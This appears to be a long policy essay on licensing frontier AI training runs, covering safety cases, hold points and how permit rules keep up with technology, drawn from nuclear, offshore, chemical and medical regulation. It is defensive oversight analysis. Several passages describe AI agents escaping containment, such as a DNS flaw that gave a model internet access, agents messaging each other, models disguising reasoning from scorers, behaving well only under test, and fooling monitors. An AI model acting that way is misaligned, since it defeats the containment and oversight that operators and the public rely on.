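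Developers and regulators in several dangerous industries put this kind of material together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases for AI as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training would make the same kind of argument about a run.

A proof starts with a claim, which should be specific enough for someone to try to refute. For example, "No agent in this run can reach a computer outside the data centre between 20 May and 9 June" can be tested, whereas "The model is safe" is too vague to be useful.

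The developer then explains why the claim should be true. It might say that it has blocked the only three routes an agent could use to get out: the network, equipment that staff carry in and out, and a person persuaded to help. Listing the routes lets a reviewer ask whether there is another.

The developer then needs evidence that each route is blocked, and that evidence has to match the claim. *Certified Safe* describes an American company that began selling a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in 1937 after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The laboratory may have done those tests well, but nobody had tested whether the medicine was toxic, and it killed more than 100 people. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it shows that a model refuses dangerous requests and concludes that the model won't try to escape.

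The last step is review by someone who has a reason to doubt the case. A common weakness is a hidden connection between safeguards. Suppose containment fails in one run in 100 and monitors miss one escape in 20. Multiplying these gives an unnoticed escape in one run in 2,000, but only if the two failures are independent. A model clever enough to escape is probably also better than average at fooling monitors. If the monitors miss half of actual escapes, the figure is one in 200.

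### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

The safety case owes much of its reputation to the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988 the night shift on the North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire for some time, partly because their managers were reluctant to shut down without approval from shore.

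Piper Alpha had a paper permit system meant to prevent exactly this mistake, and government inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the crew did not use the permit system properly and that the inspections were too superficial to reveal it. He recommended that each operator be required to analyse its own platform's hazards and persuade a regulator that it had them under control. He also wanted the government to move responsibility for offshore safety out of the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production as well. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over in 1991, and regulations made in 1992 made it illegal to operate a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

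Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale. It is hard to say how much safety cases contributed, because the industry also changed its equipment, training and management in the same years.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006 the ageing patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, written mostly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. The official *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire and left many other hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off work that it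 had not properly checked.

An AI developer that has already rented 50,000 chips will face the same temptation to start from the conclusion that its training run is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to read and written by people who know the equipment. That is good advice for AI, where a model can now produce 14,000 pages of plausible argument within hours. The authority should limit the length and ask the developer to say which piece of evidence, if false, would invalidate the whole case.

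### How much proof is enough

Even after reading everything, the reviewer will never be certain, so the authority needs a standard of proof. The usual standards are all hard to apply when nobody knows how often accidents happen.

The American nuclear standard, "reasonable assurance", requires less than certainty. An official applies it by judging whether the developer has dealt convincingly with every known serious hazard, which can be done without knowing how often accidents happen. An authority could adopt the standard immediately, but AI has nothing like the detailed rules that support it in nuclear licensing, so two competent officials could reach opposite decisions on the same application.

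Britain requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. For example, a test might delay a training run by ten days, at a cost of $24 million, to help prevent an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. If the test lowers the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point, it saves $100 million on average and the developer must do it. If it lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points, it saves $1 million and the developer can refuse. Nobody knows which figure is right, so the calculation can't show whether the test is required.

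ALARP is still useful because British inspectors begin by asking whether a company follows recognised good practice. OpenAI has said that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Under ALARP, a competitor that left its models connected would have to explain why it couldn't do the same. But a risk can be as low as practicable and still be unacceptably high. HSE therefore combines ALARP with an upper limit, and normally treats a worker's yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above one in 1,000, whatever it would cost to reduce.

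A numerical limit on risk would be the hardest standard to apply honestly, though it looks the strictest. Suppose the law allowed a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per run. After n runs without a catastrophe, regulators could be 95% confident that the chance per run is below about 3/n, so a safety record alone could show compliance only after about 30,000 runs. At ten frontier runs a year, that would take 3,000 years. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by calculating the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they have observed in large numbers, but developers can't calculate a model's risk this way because it has no such parts.

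Numerical limits do work for individual safeguards. If testers plant 300 varied pieces of misbehaviour and the monitors catch them all, the miss rate is probably below 1% for misbehaviour of that sort. The authority should set numerical limits for what it can measure, choose precautions by whether they keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and have an official judge whether the remaining doubt still allows reasonable assurance.

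The main disagreement about licensing is over that judgement. If the authority refuses every run whose risk it can't put a limit on, it will refuse all frontier runs, which amounts to a ban. Approving every run that nobody can show to be dangerous would make the licence little more than a notification requirement. At present, developers make the judgement themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model under development once it reaches the highest danger level. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, and a board committee oversees them.

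### Two schemes for approving a run

*Certified Safe* deals with the uncertainty by splitting the proof into three stages. The Training Authorization is based on security and a forecast. The requirements for release are set during training, once checkpoints have begun to show what the model is like. After training, the developer performs the agreed experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and issues a deployment card stating how the developer may use the model and what safety measures the developer must maintain.

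This is better than demanding a full safety case on the first day, because nobody has to write the final tests before seeing the model. The proposal lists two problems of proof among its main obstacles. The regulator may be unable to write a complete list of requirements, and it may be impossible to design experiments that reliably show the model meets them. A developer could then pass every test on an incomplete list. The proposal recommends improving the tests urgently, before any approval system begins.

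In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes introducing approval gradually. Developers would first have to notify the government of planned frontier runs. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, security and plans for testing. This might be a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually each run might need the regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do, and it would not go ahead if the regulator remained unconvinced.

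Belfield argues that the burden would be small because developers already plan such expensive runs carefully. That is true of writing the assessment, but not of waiting for a decision or being refused. His sequence would let officials read dozens of risk assessments and learn which forecasts came true before they had to refuse anyone, but dangerous models could arrive while officials are still learning.

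### OpenAI's guidelines for its own runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI accepted a good part of the argument in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

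OpenAI's guidelines cover containment, monitoring and training that doesn't reward bad behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that scores it. A model whose reasoning affects its score could learn to disguise that reasoning. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

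*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports on OpenAI's new rules for who can stop a training run. Someone from outside the group making the case must write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. The senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, whereas in June the hacking tests continued by default.

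Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, though, and its competitors will not wait for them if they hesitate. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines are a good list of aspirations, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He is right about this, because failed attempts are the best warning a developer will get.

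Some outside review has started. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can use some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints and training data. Transluce will also see safety case documents. Apollo will examine four claims that would fit well at the top of a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests don't provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

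The assessors are in a weaker position than a regulator. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that their assessments are short pilots with an agreed scope, and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired object that this makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but their objection is sound. A reviewer with a reason to doubt the developer also needs the right to inspect what the developer would rather keep hidden.

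### An application with three hold points

Here is how the imaginary developer might apply, with the proof divided among three hold points.

Before 1 March, the developer claims that thieves could not take the model file, that it can stop the run within a minute of an order, and that the loss will reach 1.80 by 20 May, give or take 0.02. It also predicts a range for the model's score on hacking tests. The evidence is a report by outsiders who spent six weeks trying to steal a dummy file, the time recorded in a surprise drill, the results of the trial models, and the accuracy of the developer's previous forecasts. The authority refuses consent if the outsiders got the dummy file or the drill failed. Poor past forecasts lead to extra checks. The developer doesn't have to finish its containment yet, because the model only predicts text for the first 80 days. If a checkpoint scores above the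 predicted range on the hacking tests, the run pauses immediately instead of at the next hold point.

Before reinforcement learning starts on 20 May, the developer claims that no agent can leave its closed-off computers, and that staff would notice and stop any attempt within an hour. In early May, while the run continues, the strongest existing models and a recent checkpoint try to break out of a physically isolated copy of the training system. Testers plant 300 incidents of misbehaviour for the monitors to find. The developer also hands over the dissent and its reply to it. The run would stop if a model escaped and the developer couldn't explain and fix the escape, if the monitors missed a planted incident, or if a serious objection went unanswered. The authority should also refuse if the person on call at night needs a manager's permission to stop the run, a lesson from the platforms that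 kept pumping towards Piper Alpha.

On 9 June the developer wants to let its staff use the model, and claims that it will do only what they ask. The evidence can be much better now that there is a model to examine. The developer can provide a complete record of what the agents did during reinforcement learning, including failed attempts to break rules, and a comparison with the previous model on honesty and staying within instructions. Outside reviewers choose which records to read. The authority withholds consent if the model is more deceptive than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, or if it behaves well only when it recognises a test, since its good results would then prove very little. The security conditions have to continue after a refusal because the dangerous model file still exists.

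The authority could allow a smaller round of reinforcement learning and use the results to decide about the full one, instead of refusing outright on 20 May, when $192 million has already been spent on chips. OpenAI did this voluntarily in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run and used smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The DNS escape still happened a month later, so an authority using this method would need to keep its power to stop the larger run after it starts.

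## How do permit rules keep up with changing technology?

A regulator who wrote containment rules for AI training at the start of 2026 would probably not have anticipated agents leaving messages for one another, which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were doing by July. Older industries have had the same problem, because regulators write rules for the technology they know. Britain gave chemical works a duty that became stricter as equipment improved. The EU revises industrial permits on a timetable, American nuclear regulators wrote a new rulebook, and American medical regulators approve some changes in advance.

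### A standard that rises by itself

Victorian alkali works made soda for glass, soap and textiles by treating salt with sulphuric acid, which gave off hydrochloric acid gas. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* puts their releases of the gas in the 1850s at about 115,000 tons a year, from 250,000 tons of salt. Neighbours who sued usually lost because they couldn't prove which works had killed their trees. William Gossage, a manufacturer, had invented a tower in 1836 that condensed almost all the gas, but no law made anyone use it. The Alkali Act of 1863 required every works to condense at least 95% of the gas.

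Treating 250,000 tons of salt can produce about 156,000 tons of the gas, so at that level of production the Act would have allowed 7,800 tons to escape, 93% less than in the 1850s. That figure is the legal limit, not measured emissions. The Environment & Society Portal's *England passes first Alkali Acts* says that the Acts reduced emissions significantly despite several loopholes. But the Acts' inspectors had good reason to report success, and Hawes, in a study of the alkali town of St Helens, points out that most accounts draw heavily on their annual reports.

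The 95% limit had two weaknesses. A works that doubled its production could legally double its emissions, and inspectors had to know how much gas the works had produced as well as how much had escaped. In 1874 Parliament introduced a limit that inspectors could check by measuring the acid in the chimney, a fifth of a grain per cubic foot of escaping air (about 0.46 grams per cubic metre). A works could in principle meet this limit by diluting the acid with more air, so it made sense that by 1906 the law contained both limits.

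The two numerical limits would not tighten when somebody built a better tower. Robert Angus Smith, the first chief inspector, and his colleague Alfred Fletcher therefore wanted manufacturers to use the "best practicable means" of controlling their gases, without waiting for a perfect solution. The principle was in the Alkali Act by 1881. Under the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906*, an owner had to condense the acid gas and use the best practicable means to stop other noxious gases escaping and to make harmless whatever did escape. The duty covered both the equipment and how staff used and supervised it. Once a better method had proved affordable at one works, inspectors could expect it at others without a new Act of Parliament.

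Parliament also extended the Acts to other chemicals and processes. A period article, reprinted as HackerNoon's *alkali manufactories*, counted more than 1,000 registered works.

"Practicable" meant little until an inspector and an owner agreed on what a particular works could achieve, and they reached those agreements in private. Smith avoided prosecutions wherever he could. Few works employed a qualified chemist at first, so his inspectors advised owners on how to run their plants. His reports to Parliament listed works by number, not name. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation* notes that manufacturers supported the approach, which may have been sensible or merely comfortable. In 1974 the campaigner Maurice Frankel published a long attack on the inspectorate for its secrecy and its closeness to industry. The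 inspectorate later became part of larger agencies.

Smith's methods had some merit. He began with four sub-inspectors for the whole country, too few to fight every owner in court, and he needed the owners' help to find better techniques. But he also monitored them. Fletcher designed a device that sampled the gas in a flue for days at a time, and the inspectors sealed it so that nobody at the works could tamper with it.

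### Revising permits on a timetable

The EU defines the "best available techniques" for each industry and revises the definitions periodically. Its Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers about 50,000 sites, including power stations, steelworks and large pig farms. Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data through an EU office in Seville, which drafts a reference document for each industry. The European Commission then adopts the main conclusions as a binding decision. These conclusions usually include the range of emissions that a plant using those techniques should achieve.

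After the Commission publishes a decision, national authorities have four years to reconsider the permit of every plant whose main activity it covers, tighten the permit if necessary, and make sure the plant complies. The directive says the Commission should aim to update each reference document within eight years of the previous version. Even if everyone keeps to this timetable, it could take eight years for a new decision to cover a technique that appears just after the last one, and four more before every plant has to match it.

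Updating permit rules can take more than a decade. The EU's reference document for large combustion plants, mostly power stations, dated from 2006. The Commission published new conclusions in August 2017, which gave existing plants until August 2021 to comply, 15 years after the earlier document. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the 2017 decision because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules to adopt it. The court left the decision in effect for up to a year, and the Commission adopted it again that November.

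Amendments adopted in 2024, which member states had to put into national law by July 2026, dealt mainly with a different weakness. Authorities could previously set a plant's limit anywhere in the published range, and many chose the lenient end. They must now set the strictest limit each plant can achieve. The amendments also created a centre to look for promising new techniques, and extended the time a plant may spend testing one under relaxed limits from nine to 30 months. They did not change the four-year deadline for permits.

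The timetable's great advantage over Smith's private bargains is that a resident near a steelworks can read the conclusions, compare them with the permit and ask why they differ. Old plants also have to catch up eventually. The drawback is that participants argue a great deal over the data, since they know the numbers will become legal limits.

### Writing a new rulebook

Tightening a rule's numerical limits doesn't help when a new technology works differently from the old one. The NRC's basic reactor rules date from 1956, and the agency developed them around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as the coolant. For example, existing water-cooled plants must have a massive concrete building to contain radioactive material in an accident. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) explains that some newer designs run at close to atmospheric pressure,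 and that some of their developers claim less radioactive material could escape and want to omit the building.

Old rules can also leave out dangers. Sodium reacts with water and air, and many earlier sodium-cooled reactors had trouble with leaks and fires, but rules written for water-cooled plants don't need to cover burning coolant. TerraPower had to get exemptions from rules that didn't fit its sodium reactor, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear", according to Patel.

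The NRC wrote one alternative rulebook, Part 53, for any type of reactor, rather than a separate set of rules for each technology, which the National Academies thought would be a huge undertaking. The applicant analyses possible accidents, usually through a probabilistic risk assessment, and designs the plant to meet safety goals, much as TerraPower did under Part 50. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), Part 53 allows several barriers working together to replace the single containment building. It also allows a company to load fuel at a factory, ship the reactor ready to use, and run some plants remotely.

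This freedom makes the application harder to write. Orrick expects applicants to need more rigorous analysis because they can no longer just point to a prescribed design feature. Some companies complained about this kind of analysis before the rule was finished. Oklo, which was designing a very small reactor, thought the analysis was needlessly complicated and submitted a simpler safety argument under the older rules. The NRC stopped reviewing the application because Oklo had not adequately answered its questions. The final Part 53 accepts other systematic methods as well as probabilistic ones.

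A new rulebook can also lower a standard. The draft of Part 53 would have required operators to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a standard similar to best practicable means. Campbell, of the law firm K&L Gates, reported that the final version dropped that wording. The NRC said its general radiation rules were enough. Those rules still protect the public, but the final Part 53 does not itself require operators to keep improving.

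In January 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write the new framework by the end of 2027. NRC staff proposed a plan in April 2020, the commissioners approved it that October, and the staff finished a draft in March 2023. The commissioners replied in a package of more than 1,300 pages, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, and the NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024. The final rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC finished almost two years before Congress's deadline, as it announced (NRC 2026), but it had originally promised the final rule for October 2024.

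Part 53 is optional, and the older licensing routes remain open. This probably made it easier to adopt, since the owners of existing plants value stable rules and didn't have to give theirs up. It also means that the NRC has three sets of licensing rules to maintain. On 1 July, two months after Part 53 took effect, the agency proposed changes to all three. One change would let a company begin construction, subject to conditions, once the agency had accepted its application for review. That may be reasonable for a reactor with no fuel in it, but starting a training run at that stage would be much riskier.

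### Using another agency's tests

In April 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a quicker way to license new reactor designs. The Departments of Energy and Defense (now also called the Department of War) can authorise some demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) explains that a company could cite such an authorisation, and the reactor's successful tests, as evidence when applying for a commercial licence. The company would have to identify any changes, such as to the design, site or hazards, and the NRC would concentrate on the new risks.

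The proposal drew 136 comments. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that the NRC would lose its independence and that military reactors might follow different safety standards. The agency replied that it would still review every application independently, according to FedScoop, and added a subsection confirming that its safety standards had not changed. It finalised the rule on 22 October, and ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication.

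An AI authority could similarly accept tests by another agency or results from a developer's earlier licensed run, but it should be more cautious than the NRC. A second reactor can be nearly identical to the first, whereas a developer starts a new run to get a more capable model. The new model might escape from its closed-off computers even if last year's model failed to.

### Approving changes in advance

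Medical software that analyzes scans or monitors patients can change every time its maker retrains it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without another application.

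The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain three things:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making the change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and the way the maker will release it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

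Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when an adult patient's condition is getting worse. Its plan allows retraining on data from more hospitals, provided the new version still catches at least 95% of emergencies and gives no more false alarms than the old one. If a retrained version catches 96% with fewer false alarms, the company can release it at once. If it catches 93%, the company must keep the old version. To use the software on children, the company has to apply again however good the results are, because the plan covers only adults.

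The law requires the device to be acceptable without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor product approved by promising to improve it later. The guidance also advises companies to propose a limited number of specific changes that they can test. If a plan promised only "improvements to the algorithm", the FDA would be approving a future version of the device that nobody had described.

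The main weakness is that the FDA reviews the method beforehand but leaves the maker to judge the result. A careless company could run the agreed tests badly, and the agency might find out only at an inspection or after patients had been harmed. Still, a company that can improve its software quickly is less likely to leave a known fault in place while it waits for paperwork.

### What happens to existing licence holders

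A regulator that improves its rules has to decide whether the new rules apply to existing permit holders. Exempting them is called grandfathering. It is fair to someone who built a plant in good faith under the old rules, but it can encourage owners to keep old equipment too long. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set national standards for new power plants and exempted most existing ones, which gave their owners a reason to keep dirty coal plants running for decades.

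The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require changes to a nuclear plant it has already approved, including its design and procedures, because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must normally show that such a change, called a "backfit", would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or to bring the plant into line with rules that already applied to it.

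Suppose a new valve would cost $20 million and lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by one in 10,000 over the plant's remaining life. The average benefit is $5 million, less than the cost, so the NRC could not require the valve as an improvement. If the plant would be unacceptably dangerous without the valve, the NRC could require it regardless of cost. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the agency used this power to make American plants prepare portable pumps and generators for a long power outage.

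The case for the backfit rule is that nobody will invest in a 40-year plant if the regulator can require design changes every year. Frequent changes can also introduce new mistakes. The case against the rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the regulator. An applicant must show that a new plant is safe, but once the plant is running, the NRC must show that an improvement is worth making, which is hard because evidence about rare accidents is always limited. The EU is stricter with old plants, since its four-year deadline applies to them too.

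The rules on which facilities are protected from new requirements are still changing. In January 2026 the NRC declared that the backfit rule covers commercial nuclear facilities that do not generate power (PolicyRisk, *NRC Targets Commercial Nukes for Safety Rule Tweaks*, 2026). In September it proposed changing how it sets new requirements for existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

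Investors in a training run need much less protection than investors in a reactor. The imaginary run lasts 100 days, so a developer that began under February's rules could finish under them, and the new rules could apply to its next run. But if a change is needed to prevent serious harm, the authority should be able to impose it at the next hold point, or immediately if the danger is urgent. If such a change delayed the run by five days, the idle chips would cost the developer about $12 million, which is only 5% of the run's chip costs.

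Grandfathering would do more damage where a permission lasts longer than the run. If a developer had its data centre's security approved once for several runs, as suggested earlier, it might still be relying on that approval after much better hackers, human or artificial, had appeared. Such an approval should expire after perhaps a year, and the authority should be able to reopen it after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Grandfathering a model in use poses a similar problem, because its developer may keep it running long after the authority has learned how to test it properly.

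### Which method suits a training run?

A revision cycle like the EU's would be far too slow as the main method. Even Part 53 took more than seven years from Congress's order to its effective date. If the largest training runs doubled in size every six months for that long, they would become more than 20,000 times larger. Growth will probably slow before then, but regulators shouldn't count on it. An annual review of thresholds and tests would be useful if the authority had other ways to act between reviews.

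The "best practicable means" standard would work well for containment and monitoring. An authority that reads every developer's application would know which safeguards other developers already use, and could ask an applicant why it lacks one of them. The authority would face Smith's problem of passing on a good idea without giving away the trade secrets of the firm that had it. It could describe the result it expects without saying how the first developer achieved it.

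The AI authority should also avoid Smith's secrecy as far as it can. It could publish a short account of each decision, naming the developer and explaining why it accepted or rejected a safeguard, but leaving out sensitive details. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the standard was rising. The authority would also need a fixed minimum, like the one in the 1906 Act or HSE's upper limit on risk.

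Advance approval fits the run itself better than any of the other methods, because engineers will want to change things while it is under way. Suppose the imaginary developer expects to add new programming tasks during reinforcement learning, which starts on 20 May. Its plan could say the following:

| Proposed change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Replace faulty chips with the same type | Record the change and carry on. |
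| Add programming tasks that use only the tools already approved | Train a copy on the new tasks for a day and repeat the hacking and containment tests. If the results stay within the agreed limits, use the tasks in the main run. If not, drop them and tell the authority. |
| Change a network setting | Have a second team test the isolation of the system before training resumes. |
| Give agents a new way to communicate, or live internet access | Stop and apply for consent. |

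The network setting deserves its own row. It sounds like routine maintenance, but a flaw in one gave OpenAI's model internet access in September.

The limits also need a fixed starting point. If each of 20 successive changes raised the model's hacking score by 2%, all of them could pass a rule allowing rises of up to 5% at a time, but together they would raise the score by almost half (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one the authority last examined, rather than with the previous version.

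Advance approval has a more serious limitation for AI. The hospital's warning software has one job, and its maker can measure how well it does it. A frontier model has no single job, so a change that passes every agreed test might still give it an ability that nobody thought to test for. The plan should cover only changes whose effects the developer can measure reasonably well. For other changes, there is no good substitute for pausing to ask the regulator.

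A new rulebook would be worth the trouble only if the technology changed fundamentally. For example, if developers built models that never stopped learning, training would no longer happen in runs with a beginning and an end, so licensing a run would no longer make sense. Rules that state the required result would probably last longer than rules about particular chips or training methods. But the 1956 reactor rules lasted well for the technology they were written for, so a regulator shouldn't expect to foresee every technology that might replace the current one.

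### What belongs in the statute

How well permit rules keep up with technology depends largely on how easy each provision is to change. A legislature may take years to amend a statute. An agency can amend its own rules, usually after public comment. It can also revise its guidance, which explains one acceptable way to comply but isn't binding. A condition in a single licence can change in days.

| Where the decision belongs | What it should contain |
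|---|---|
| Statute | The ban on unlicensed runs, the purpose of the licence, the standard of safety, the powers to refuse and to stop a run, penalties, appeals, and upper and lower bounds for the compute threshold |
| Rule | The current threshold within those bounds, the usual hold points, the contents of an application, and the test for imposing new requirements on existing licensees |
| Guidance | Acceptable ways to test a model, contain it and monitor it, with examples of good practice |
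| Licence condition | The limits for one run, the tools its agents may use, and the changes the developer may make without asking |

Setting the licensing threshold partly in statute and partly by agency rule would let the agency respond as algorithms improve, while elected legislators would still make the larger political choice. The safety standard should be set entirely in the statute, so that an agency under pressure to approve runs quickly cannot relax it by editing a manual.

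Guidance can take longer than a rule. The NRC took 203 days to turn its April proposal on other agencies' tests into a final rule. The accompanying guidance took 220 days from its draft to its effective date of 23 November, according to dates in The Vanguard USA. The imaginary developer could have finished two runs in either period. This is another reason to let an AI authority issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, as long as the rule expires on a set date unless the authority confirms it.

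The authority would have to use licence conditions for anything faster, which brings back the danger of private bargains. A developer with good lawyers might negotiate easier terms than its competitors, and each concession would look too small and technical to matter. The authority could guard against this by using a standard set of conditions, like the 36 that ONR attaches to every British nuclear licence, and by publishing its reasons whenever it departed from them. If it kept granting the same departure, it should change the standard condition for everyone.

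## What happens when a licensing agency is merged into a larger body?

The officials who wrote such conditions for AI would probably work in a small unit inside a much bigger department. The FRONTIER Act would put its new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would belong to the Energy Department. Even an agency that starts out independent may not stay independent, because governments often reorganise their agencies. Three older safety agencies, which inspected chemical works, nuclear reactors and steamboats, were reorganised seven times in total.

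An agency's name is a poor guide to whether its work survives a merger. Britain still inspects its railways, but the Railway Inspectorate it set up in 1840 no longer has that name. According to History of Occupational Safety and Health, the inspectorate belonged to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from 1990 to 2006, then moved to the rail regulator, and became the Safety Directorate in 2009. An agency can also keep its name but lose its experienced staff. More useful questions are who can refuse a permit, whether the people who understand the hazard are still there, who leads and pays them, and whether they still enforce the rules.

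### The Alkali Inspectorate joins HSE

By 1970, five British government departments and seven inspectorates shared responsibility for safety at work. A committee under Lord Robens proposed combining most of them. Factory inspectors checked the air inside a chemical works, for example, while alkali inspectors checked what came out of its chimney, and Robens saw no sense in dividing the job when the same equipment caused both problems. Parliament agreed, and the Alkali Inspectorate joined the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on 1 January 1975.

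The Alkali Inspectorate was a tiny part of HSE. The Science Council's *Background Study No. 40*, a Canadian survey from the 1970s, counted 42 alkali inspectors at the end of 1974, out of about 1,400 inspectors in HSE. The 42 alkali inspectors covered some 2,170 plants, or about 52 each. The law that created HSE also introduced unlimited fines in the higher courts and prison sentences of up to two years. These powers made less difference than they might have, because the alkali inspectors rarely prosecuted. From 1970 to 1974 they brought between five and nine cases a year, mostly against small offenders such as people who burned cables. They won about half of these cases, and the average fine was about £50.

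The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing group of independent advisers, had asked the government to delay the move until the Commission could report on air pollution, but the government went ahead. In January 1976 the Commission reported that the move had created an "inherent organisational bias against environmental problems". It argued that people accept more pollution at work than they would at home. A factory worker is usually a healthy adult who breathes the air for about 40 hours a week, but a baby in the house next door may breathe it for all 168 hours. An agency that exists to protect workers might not think much about the baby or the neighbouring farmer's crops.

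The merger also made the inspectorate more secretive. The 1974 law in effect stopped inspectors from publishing the emissions of individual works, although another law passed that year let local authorities obtain and publish the figures.

The government took almost seven years to answer the Commission, and then kept the inspectors where they were. Lord Ashby, the Commission's first chairman, complained about this in the House of Lords in March 1983, saying that the inspectors now worked for an organisation with "a totally different and sometimes conflicting purpose" (Hansard, 1983). Lord Skelmersdale replied for the government that the inspectors still worked in the same building as the environment department's air pollution officials, and that a memorandum set out who was responsible for what.

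Ashby had an interest in defending the Commission's advice. But the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, also wanted the inspectors back in the environment department. That could mean the merger was a mistake, or that factory owners had been comfortable with the old arrangement. Nobody in the debate named a factory that had polluted more because its inspector now belonged to HSE, and Ashby expected the inspectors to keep caring about the environment. The merger probably harmed the inspectorate's standing more than its daily work.

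### Pollution that moves

Britain's pollution controls had a more serious fault, which was older than HSE. Separate authorities controlled releases to air, water and land, so a company could satisfy one authority by moving its waste to where another was responsible. Ashby described how the Bankside and Battersea power stations in London used river water to wash sulphur dioxide out of their smoke, which polluted the Thames. The alkali inspectors had no legal power over the river, but they agreed informally with the operators to stop the washing and use tall chimneys instead. Baroness Robson pointed out that pollution from Britain's tall chimneys was reaching Norway. By one estimate, 40% of the acid rain that fell there came from Britain.

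Suppose a factory releases 100 kilograms of a pollutant into the air every day. Its owner could install a washer, which would leave 10 kilograms in the air and put 90 in the river, or switch to a cleaner process that releases 20 kilograms into the air and 20 into the river. An inspector who is responsible only for air will prefer the washer because it leaves less in the air, even though total releases would be 100 kilograms with the washer and 40 with the cleaner process. An inspector who controls both air and river releases can choose the cleaner process.

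The Royal Commission found that most alkali inspectors it spoke to had no contact with their counterparts in water and waste, and that some thought this was a good thing. It proposed a single pollution inspectorate that would look for the "best practicable environmental option", which extended best practicable means to air, water and land together. According to Hansard (1982), the government said it wholly supported the concept but did not propose a new inspectorate, and hoped that the existing authorities would co-operate.

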